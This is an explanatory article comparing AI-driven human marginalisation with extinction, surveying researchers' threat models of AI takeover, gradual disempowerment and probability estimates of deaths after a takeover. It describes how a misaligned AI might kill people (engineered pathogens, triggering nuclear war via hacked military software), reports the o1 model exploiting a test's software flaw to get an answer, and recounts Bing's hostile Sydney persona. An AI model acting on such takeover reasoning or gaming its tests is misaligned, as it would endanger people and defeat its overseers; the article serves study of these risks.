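# Will AI coexist with humans or displace them? Marginalisation and extinction compared

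## The possible outcomes and the terms used for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day surpass humans at everything that confers power, from paid work and scientific research to persuasion and war. Researchers in AI safety, economics, law and philosophy disagree about what would then happen to people. The futures they describe include extinction, in which everyone is dead, and marginalisation, in which ten billion people live well, perhaps better than anyone does today, but decide nothing that matters because AI systems determine where civilisation goes next. Writers apply phrases such as "existential catastrophe" to both, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the other. The two have different causes, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

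### AI systems and their routes to power

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that humans do. The AI company OpenAI sets a slightly lower bar in its charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most such work (quoted in Salib and Goldstein, 2026, *AI Rights for Human Safety*). Both definitions depend on what a system can do, including whether it can carry out long plans in the real world, and neither requires consciousness.

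A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, but it need not be hostile. Misalignment comes in degrees. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, which is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent.

In a *takeover*, AIs seize effectively all power against human wishes, whether quickly or after long preparation. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, excludes cases where AIs gain their power by trading for it and largely honour the deals. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes takeover from two other ways people might lose power. A small group of humans could use AI to subdue everyone else, or the spread of AI could make the world too complex for humans to understand and steer.

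In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence step by step, without any seizure of power, as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, and apply it to economies and states as well as machines. They argue that a society can gradually stop serving human interests even while each AI system in it does exactly what it is told. If they are right, solving the technical problem of misaligned AI would not be enough to keep humans in charge.

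### Coexistence, marginalisation, displacement and extinction

*Coexistence* means that humans and advanced AIs both persist and that humans keep a real share of control over their common future. The word can also mean only that both persist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model humans and AI systems as two interacting populations and ask whether both can last. A world in which AIs maintained a large, contented human population with no say in anything would count as coexistence in this second sense. Under the first definition, it would be *marginalisation*, which means that humans survive, perhaps comfortably, but no longer have meaningful influence over the future.

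*Displacement* is the most ambiguous of these terms. It means that AIs take the place humans held, as workers, decision-makers or users of resources, so it covers both the loss of humanity's role and the loss of its existence. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found both predictions among the expert opinions they surveyed. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, possibly nearly all, while people still take part in the economy, if only as owners of capital and consumers. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect AI far beyond human ability to escape control, after which humanity dies out or permanently loses its power. An economist and a safety researcher could therefore agree that AI will displace humans while predicting entirely different outcomes. The extinction doctrine itself groups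 extinction with permanent loss of power, which obscures much of the disagreement about marginalisation and extinction.

The remaining view in the survey, the dominance doctrine, holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower all rivals. Humans would still be in control in such a world, but very few of them. Similarly, when Bales discusses humanity's loss of influence as a species, he does not include a civilisation that follows the whims of one human dictator. The claim that "humanity" keeps control is therefore compatible with tyranny.

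*Extinction* means that no living humans remain, though the edge cases are disputed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the strict biological sense, in which no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Redwood Research requires that takeover cause the deaths of all humans within 300 years, except for people who make an informed choice to stop existing or to become something very unlike a human. It does not count consensual "uploading", the copying of a person's mind into a computer, as death, but it does count people as dead if AIs have altered them without consent into extremely different people. If everyone on Earth willingly uploaded, humanity would be extinct by the biological definition but not by Redwood Research's.

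### Three endpoints, each with its own burden of proof

Sienicki and Sienicki sort the worst results of AI into three endpoints: biological extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. In irreversible collapse, people may remain alive, but humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. *Disempowerment* in general is the loss of humanity's ability to determine its own future, and it can happen to a population that stays numerous and prosperous.

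These outcomes do not lie on a single scale of damage. A catastrophe could kill billions but leave survivors who rebuild and govern themselves. A peaceful century could end with people healthy but no longer in charge of anything important. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of the world using three separate quantities (biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency) and say that a collapse in one does not automatically cause the others to collapse.

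Each endpoint therefore needs its own causal argument. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps by which a catastrophe could lead to extinction. An AI-related hazard must have serious real-world effects, those effects must spread widely, attempts to intervene must fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe must follow, and then survival and recovery must fail too. The last step is demanding because people are scattered over the planet, they depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt to its loss. An AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to eliminate every survivor.

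Collapse needs a different explanation, one that shows why the survivors could never reorganise. Even if they had not done so by some date, they might still be able to later. Permanent disempowerment takes fewer steps and may involve no disaster. Authority over important decisions passes to AI systems, and people gradually lose meaningful agency and then the means of restoring it.

The difference also matters for anyone adding up probabilities. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about. Then

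P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has occurred. Disempowerment by slow delegation belongs in the last term. An estimate of existential risk that considers only wars, pandemics and violent takeovers sets that term to zero, usually without saying so. Nor can one simply add up the risks of the separate endpoints, because they overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a probability of 5 percent and permanent loss of human agency 10 percent. If the larger figure already includes the worlds in which humans have died out, the chance of one or the other is 10 percent, not 15.

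### Why permanence matters

Dependence on AI, or a temporary loss of control, does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People constantly hand decisions to doctors, pilots and governments, and mostly keep some way of changing the arrangement. Meaningful agency, as Sienicki and Sienicki understand it, requires that humans can, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the rules under which AI operates, but not that they supervise every action of every machine. A government might run most of its ministries with AI and still meet this standard if it had the power and knowledge to replace the systems.

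Without a condition of permanence, the category would include almost everything. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense exists at several levels, and losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. It is also relative, since one group may control a situation in which another has lost control. Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop people from achieving their goals. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for this kind of loss has existed for a long time, at levels of AI well below superhuman. Their definition helps trace how people lose control of things they care about, but by itself it does not distinguish a failed payroll system from the end of human self-government.

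The claim of permanence is also the hardest to support. Kulveit and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could become "effectively irreversible". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and that in one of them people never challenge the AI systems that come to orchestrate society. This is a sound objection to any account that leaves out resistance, but it has less force against Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that resistance might fail because economic, cultural and political pressures to adopt AI reinforce one another. Their argument gives a reason why reversal would be difficult, but it does not show that reversal would be impossible, which it would have to be for the loss to be permanent.

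### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People can lose influence and still have plenty, or lose so much that they can no longer look after themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which humans hold a shrinking share of influence but may be doing well in absolute terms. If the world economy grew a hundredfold while the share humans control fell from nearly all of it to 2 percent, people would have about twice the resources they have now, and AI systems would direct the other 98 percent. Income from capital, government payments or a universal basic income could keep households comfortable even as wages fell to very little. Most economic activity might serve AI operations, for purposes that mean nothing to humans.

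*Absolute disempowerment* leaves people with too little influence to meet their own needs. AIs might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable for people even in an economy that looked rich by the usual measures. Or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, because humans had so little of the money. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live within a system they neither understand nor influence. But a farmer has a reason to feed cattle, whereas an economy that had no use for humans might not provide for them.

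The same distinction applies outside the economy. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the example of many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have only a marginal place within modern states. Human culture could likewise flourish while no longer affecting the direction of the world. In politics, relative disempowerment might bring less crime, better public services and elections that change little. With absolute disempowerment, citizens would live under laws they could not understand, in a state that treated them as an inconvenience.

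Lasting relative disempowerment is a comfortable form of marginalisation. Absolute disempowerment puts survival in doubt, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why the step from disempowerment to extinction needs a separate argument.

### Four questions and five scenarios

These futures differ in whether humans survive, how well they live, what they can decide, and whether the outcome can be undone. Survival and welfare are separate questions because, as Redwood Research notes, some fates short of death could be as bad as death or worse. People could also live well without being able to decide much, and they are not always good judges of how much they control. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In an extreme one, an all-powerful AI maximises human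 happiness while hiding so well that people feel in control of their destiny and many doubt that the AI exists.

| Scenario | Do humans survive? | How well do they live? | What can they decide? | Can the outcome be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal takeover | No | No one remains | Nothing | No |
| Takeover that spares humans | Yes, though many may die | As well as the AIs allow | Personal matters at most | Probably not, since AIs hold effectively all power |
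| Gradual disempowerment | At first; later uncertain | Well if the loss is relative, badly if it is absolute | Less and less, even if elections and markets continue | Early on, yes; later perhaps not |
| Coexistence under law | Yes, while the peace holds | Probably well, through trade | Their own affairs and a real share of common ones | In part, while humans keep enough power to change the rules |
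| Willing succession | No, or only in a greatly altered form | Possibly well until the end | Whether to hand over, and afterwards nothing | Not once it is complete |

Tegmark's list includes earlier versions of several of these outcomes. His "Conquerors" get rid of humanity, and his "Zookeeper" keeps some people around, who lament their fate. Takeover has two rows because AIs could seize power without killing everyone. Redwood Research expects a takeover by misaligned AIs to kill a large fraction of people but considers literal extinction unlikely.

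Coexistence under law follows Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AGIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, as corporations already can. They argue that continuing to trade would then be worth more to both sides than fighting. This argument is mainly about survival. Whether humans would also keep a real share of control depends on how much they still owned after decades of trading with more capable partners. If they owned only a very small share, coexistence under law could turn into relative disempowerment even if everyone kept to their contracts.

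*Succession*, the replacement of humans by AIs as the leading form of intelligence, is the hardest outcome to fit into the scheme, because its supporters regard it as acceptable or good. Sigal Samuel's article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts a talk in which Faggella, an advocate of succession, suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI could spread it much further than humans can, perhaps humans should let it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) attributes the idea's appeal to the pain of thinking about AI risks, which people can relieve by believing that humanity's replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain why such beliefs spread, though it does not show them to be false. It also makes the word "willing" harder to apply, since people might agree to a handover mainly because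 they had come to think it unavoidable, and it is unclear who could agree on behalf of those who want humanity to continue.

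## Whether an AI that seized power would kill humans or spare them

If misaligned AIs took over and held effectively all power, people could not defend themselves. Their survival would depend on how the AIs had won, what the AIs did with the planet afterwards and whether they cared at all about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, expect everyone to die. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover, expect enormous numbers of deaths but doubt that extinction is the likely result. Both sides agree that an AI with no concern for people, and no outside reason to keep them, would kill them. They disagree about how much concern would prevent this and how likely an AI is to have that much.

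### Three routes to mass death

An AI might kill people to seize power. If it were only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole, it would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes argues that once there were enough robots to replace human workers, releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of the AI's plan much simpler. Another commenter suggests that an AI might start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking human messages.

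Greenblatt is less sure that killing people would help the AI. Mass killing early on could provoke a stronger response, and the AI might do better to build up power slowly. It might also need human allies for a while. Greenblatt adds that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Other commenters reply that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas AIs would not need one. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people because they would be less confident of winning without doing so.

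An AI takeover could kill billions of people without causing extinction. Researchers writing in Scientific American concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the species. The researchers still considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Survivors of a successful takeover would also live under AIs that could kill them too if they had a reason to.

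Industrial expansion could give AIs a reason to kill humans, or could kill them as an unintended side effect. AIs that wanted more energy and computing power would build factories, power plants and spacecraft, and machines that can copy themselves would multiply exponentially. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), waste products and heat from this construction could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

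Finally, AIs might want to harm people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could acquire odd preferences about them, such as a wish to remake their minds. It might also harm people to carry out a threat against another agent that cared about them, and the results could be worse than death. Greenblatt considers an active wish to harm unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably come to care about something less specific than the condition of people now alive.

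### The case for extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI that cares nothing for humans or any other sentient life would still have a use for the matter and energy that people live on. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The extra energy would let the AI launch its spacecraft sooner and reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps putting distant ones out of reach. The Sun holds far more energy than the biosphere, but the AI could use both, and if it enclosed or dismantled the Sun, Earth would freeze.

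Soares adds that an AI would have a strategic reason to kill humans, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. The AI could prevent this by watching everyone closely, but Soares thinks it would find killing them easier. A commenter disputes that surveillance would be much harder, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little of the energy available to an advanced civilisation.

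Being useful to an AI would not protect people for long either. The horse population fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. Soares accepts that an AI that felt this way about humans would spare them. But he believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. His conclusion therefore depends on both the claim that indifferent AIs would kill humans and the claim that misaligned AIs would be indifferent to them. The post argues only for the first claim.

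Yudkowsky and Soares defend both claims in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their reasoning. Engineers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers in training. They don't design the behaviour directly, and they can't tell from the numbers how the system will behave. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, which may differ from the ones its developers intended. Evolution, for example, selected humans for survival and reproduction, but they ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with similarly unexpected goals would look for the most efficient way to achieve them. *Resources for Chapter 5*, in the book's online supplement, mainly argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about people even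 a little.

The authors do not claim complete certainty, and they compare their title to a shout at a friend who is about to drink poison. But another page of the supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, calls everyone's death "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

Kraus mainly disputes earlier steps in the argument, namely how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what people would do before one existed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about these, humanity loses, but their book still needs to show that humans would then die. Transformer's *Book Review* criticises this part of the argument, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. They would probably reply that some people care about monkeys, as Soares says about horses. The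 question then is where such caring comes from and whether AIs might have it too.

### Why a superintelligence might not spare a little sunlight

Some people who favour rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies with a calculation. The Sun is the obvious thing for an AI to use, since it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, as *On Eating the Sun* points out. An AI could surround it with energy collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a gap as large as the share of the Sun's surroundings that Earth covers. With Earth's radius R and its distance from the Sun d, that share is

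πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth, applied to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, comes to about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he will not do so merely because he is rich. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would likewise not give up even a tiny fraction of its income for a purpose it had no interest in. People also could not count on buying the sunlight with their work, because comparative advantage does not guarantee that their labour is worth more than the resources they live on.

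The argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would try to take all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because AI companies profit from systems that persist with hard problems. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 model was given a computer security challenge whose target had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's software, started the target itself and retrieved the answer. Yudkowsky expects that a company that built an easygoing AI that needed very little would regard it as a failure and build a more ambitious one.

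Yudkowsky says he is arguing only that the size of the solar system does not by itself make people safe, because an AI must also want to spare them. He adds that an AI that did want to spare them would hardly need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a minute fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He and his critics agree that keeping people alive would take only a small share of an AI's resources, and that the outcome depends on whether the AI would be willing to give up that share.

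### What it would cost to spare people

Replying in the comments on Soares's post, Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Almost none of this gain would come from burning the biosphere for fuel. Most would come from saving time, because an AI that did not have to keep Earth habitable could expand faster. Christiano thinks keeping it habitable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. An advanced civilisation could also protect itself from human interference using less than a trillionth of its resources.

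Greenblatt reaches similar figures, estimating that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would probably lose well under a billionth of reachable resources as a result, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. The loss is so small because galaxies pass out of reach over billions of years, and a month is roughly a hundred-billionth of ten billion years.

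Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Humans spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods they doubt exist and avoiding harm to strangers. If AIs had concerns as varied as these, even a very weak preference for human survival could lead them to spare humans.

One commenter on Redwood Research's notes calls it a fallacy to infer that an AI with a slight preference for keeping humans would spare them because doing so takes only a tiny share of its resources. A billionth of the reachable galaxies may still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. The AI might likewise always choose an extra galaxy over keeping humans.

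Another commenter on the same notes gives an example of how much this matters. In it, an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use for its own purposes. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid doing so. That is a great deal of concern by ordinary standards, but eight million stars is far less than one galaxy. If there are a billion reachable galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, this AI would give up at most about a ten-trillionth of the total. It would spare people if doing so took a trillionth of a trillionth of its resources, but not if it took a billionth.

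Greenblatt replies that an AI might care enough about humans to give up a small fraction of its resources for them, however vast those resources turned out to be. Most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, even if they had strong views about how to use one. His critics answer that this reluctance may come from humans' difficulty in responding to large numbers, which a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans. So even if sparing humans took few resources, their survival would be likely only if the AI also had preferences that led it to set aside a small share of its resources for minor concerns.

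### Where slight concern might come from

Training might lead an AI to care slightly about humans. Christiano, who debated the point with Soares at length, observes that humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has seen, and that they spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. Developers train AI systems to imitate humans and reward them for appearing kind. Some kindness might survive in an AI whose goals were otherwise badly wrong, especially if it had a mixture of many different preferences. A single example is weak evidence about minds in general, but Christiano thinks it is better than intuition about which minds are likely, and that it is enough that no one should be confident AIs will not care at all.

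Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could care slightly about humans without caring in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they consider an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity died out the first time someone wished for its destruction. It might impose the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people too and build a paradise mainly for them. Its other preferences would also interfere. It might protect humans but want to edit them, just as humans who protect nature might still want to edit out the parasites.

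Christiano finds this unconvincing where the result would be as bad as death, because people trying to help another species would normally try something else if they learned that it regarded their help as murder. During their exchange, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and alter them to suit itself rather than kill them. This is a large concession on whether people would survive, though Soares regards such an outcome as another way of destroying humanity's future.

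The other possible reason for an AI to spare humans is trade with powerful agents elsewhere. An AI spreading through space might eventually meet aliens willing to trade for living humans. A stranger possibility is *acausal trade*, in which agents that can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. If other branches of reality exist, humans who kept control of AI in one branch might use some of their resources as a misaligned AI in another would want, provided that it spared the humans there. Someone might also run simulations in which AIs believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. A real AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would then have a reason to be kind.

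Greenblatt gives trade more weight than kindness, perhaps 60 percent of the combined effect. Sceptics reply that if alignment is very hard, humans kept control in few branches and have little to offer. They add that distant buyers could want many things besides the survival of one species, and that the highest bidder might prefer humans in storage or in a zoo designed for other purposes. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as dying. Nobody can test any of this, and it seems a fragile basis for much of the hope of survival.

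Even an AI with slight concern might let people die. Greenblatt gives three situations in which it would:

- **Impatience.** Some AIs might value the near future so highly that a month's delay seemed to cost them more than a millionth of everything. Greenblatt notes that such AIs would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept deals from humans.
- **Races between AIs.** A month costs a united civilisation almost nothing, but an AI that pauses while its rivals continue could lose most of its share. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
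- **Neglect.** People and organisations rarely get round to things that are very cheap and of almost no importance to them. An AI might be slightly in favour of human survival and never act on it.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt combines these considerations into an estimate of what happens if misaligned AIs take over. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. All of his inputs are structured guesses rather than measurements, but they are useful for showing which assumptions matter.

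The calculation starts with industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from whatever source, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive fails for reasons such as those above. The chance that people are protected is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70 percent.

He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, which here means that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on human survival. That would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 percent:

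0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

Some AIs might not want to expand rapidly, which raises the chance that expansion does not kill a large fraction of humanity to around 75 percent. In the other 25 percent of cases it does, and in 15 percent of all cases it kills everyone. Greenblatt does not derive the 15 percent, but it equals the chance that AIs have no motive to spare anybody. Expected deaths from expansion are about 30 percent of all people: 15 points from extinction, 7 from cases where many but not all die, and about 7 from cases with fewer deaths.

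An active wish to harm adds an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction. For the takeover itself, Greenblatt assumes that expansion does not cause extinction, and guesses that the fighting and its aftermath would kill 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If the three routes are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22,

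which is close to the 25 percent that Greenblatt reports. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die. Expected deaths are therefore

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51, or about half of humanity.

More than half of the extinction risk in this estimate comes from industrial expansion, and that share depends on a guess about whether AIs have any motive to spare people. The takeover accounts for many of the deaths but little of the extinction risk.

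All these figures are conditional on a takeover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. His figure is not comparable with the others because it allows for the possibility that AIs never take over. If the chance of takeover were 40 percent, Greenblatt's 25 percent would imply a 10 percent chance of extinction through takeover.

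### How other assumptions change the result

One commenter on Redwood Research's notes accepts the argument's structure but gives only a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care even a little. The commenter attributes about 1 percentage point of this to training, 1 to trade with humans in other branches, and the rest to aliens. If AIs with no motive to spare humans kill everyone, as Greenblatt assumes, and the other inputs stay the same, this estimate raises the chance of extinction from about 25 percent to between 86 and 91 percent.

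A less pessimistic commenter, on a copy of the notes with a longer discussion, argues that trade should be given at most a 50 percent chance of saving people from something like death, and kindness at most about 25 percent. If both chances are at their maximum and independent, there is a 37.5 percent chance that nothing protects people, which puts extinction at about 43 percent. The commenter's own odds for trade and kindness are much lower.

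Greenblatt revised his figures in the same discussion. He put the chance that AIs care enough for their own reasons at 35 percent, and the chance that trade would supply a sufficient incentive at 75 percent. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent, close to his original 85. But the 75 percent applies only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Greenblatt also accepts that the two are correlated, since a world in which kindness is rare has fewer kind trading partners. Both points should lower the 84 percent. He did become more pessimistic, raising the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25 to 35 percent and putting the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. If that last figure covers only expansion, the total chance of extinction, including the other routes,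 is about 32 percent.

Another commenter, Levin, rejects the idea that half of humanity might die. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage from a disaster until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Levin compares the range of outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh the pros and cons, because present systems often misbehave erratically.

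Levin's overall odds, which include futures without a takeover, are 29 percent for extinction or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, 8 percent for the death of between 1 and 99 percent of people, and 63 percent for fewer deaths than that. From these, Levin calculates that a takeover would kill 89 percent of people in expectation. That figure follows if the first two groups always involve a takeover and the third never does. Those two groups total 37 percentage points, of which 29 are for extinction or close to it and 8 are for outcomes that kill half of humanity on average. The calculation therefore leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt considers quite possible. If some of the 63 percent were takeovers of this kind, Levin's figure would fall.

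| Assumptions | Extinction, given takeover | Expected deaths, given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's notes: 85% chance of some motive to spare people | About 25% | About 50% |
| Trade at 50% and kindness at 25%, as upper limits | About 43% | About 63% |
| 10–15% chance of any concern | 86–91% | 91–94% |
| Levin: nearly everyone or nearly no one dies | About 78%, including a tiny remnant | About 89% |

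The second and third rows keep Greenblatt's other inputs, including his guess that 35 percent of people die when humanity survives. The estimates differ almost entirely because people disagree about the motives of AIs that do not yet exist. In the comments on Soares's post, Greenblatt himself first gave AIs a 50 percent chance of killing more than 99 percent of people and a two-thirds chance of then killing everyone, or about a 33 percent chance of extinction. He later cut the 50 percent to 20. The evidence does not support confidence in any one of these numbers, including the very high ones. But even the most optimistic figures here imply billions of deaths on average, so death after a takeover should be treated as a serious possibility.

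### What kinds of survival this allows

An AI that cared slightly about people might not leave their world as it was. Leaving Earth intact would set the AI back more than any other way of sparing people, because it would have to do its heaviest building elsewhere. Greenblatt thinks this would delay the AI's expansion by less than three years, and probably by less than one, and that the AI would still give up only around a billionth of the resources it could reach. If it did leave Earth intact, people might keep their homes, farms and cities.

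The AI would give up less by moving people into shelters. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to house everyone, pause while machines moved people indoors, and then finish wrecking the environment outside. Greenblatt expects the pause to last less than a year and probably less than a month. Later the AI could improve the shelters, or after a few decades give people a whole star, and it would give up far less by doing so than it did through the original delay.

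Uploading people could take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the total, though Greenblatt later noted that machines would have to gather and scan everyone before they died, which might take about as long as moving them into shelters. One commenter thinks an AI interested in trade would prefer uploads, since it could store them indefinitely and offer them to more kinds of buyer. It might also leave them switched off. Greenblatt agrees that an upload nobody ever runs is dead, but thinks running some of them would take so few resources that any motive at all would be enough for the AI to do it.

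Many people might regard being uploaded as death rather than survival. One commenter suggests that religious people in particular might prefer an ordinary death to being copied and traded to aliens. Greenblatt says that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths would not change his numbers much, because an AI that cared about people's preferences would usually keep their bodies alive. His critics expect an AI to make that choice by its own standards, so for them, whether humanity survives could depend on whether uploads count as survival.

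In all these cases the AIs decide where people live, how many of them there are and whether the arrangement continues, so the best result for humans of a successful takeover is marginalisation.

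## How humans could lose influence gradually, and whether they would survive it

Humans could also be marginalised without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them. An employer who needs workers has to pay them enough to live on, and a government that needs soldiers cannot risk enraging their families. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But the influence people get from being needed may matter more, and it is hard to notice because nobody has seen a large society without it.

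AI could remove that need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the more complex work around them. If AI could do the complex work too, firms, ministries and households would have sensible reasons to hand it over, and those that refused might lose out to the rest.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, people earn most of their money by making things for one another. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of US output, and pay for human work has stayed at around 60 percent of output for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, households would earn less in wages, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. Estimating how much less they would earn requires economic models.

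Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. A company that keeps people in charge of purchasing and investment may decide more slowly than its rivals. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained AI as its compute allows. Employers must follow wage, safety and tax rules for human staff that have few equivalents for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, which makes replacement more likely. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect companies to replace staff from the bottom up. In their forecast, firms first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off the ones they have, then do without managers, and in a few firms the board eventually finds that even the chief executive makes worse decisions than the AI.

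Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as cultural variants that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed people to spread them. This has limited the harm they could do, because a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their community. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began behaving as a volatile and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. News stories and social media posts about Sydney then entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. But Sydney did little damage, and it became famous because people found it fascinating, so it is only slight evidence that harmful ideas could thrive without people.

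States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, which restrains even dictators. Automated police would lack the family ties that can make human police refuse to act against protesters, and better surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew.

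### A state that lives on AI revenue

Drago and Laine compare this danger to the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals has little financial reason to educate its people. The *intelligence curse* is the same loss of incentive in states and companies that get their money from AI.

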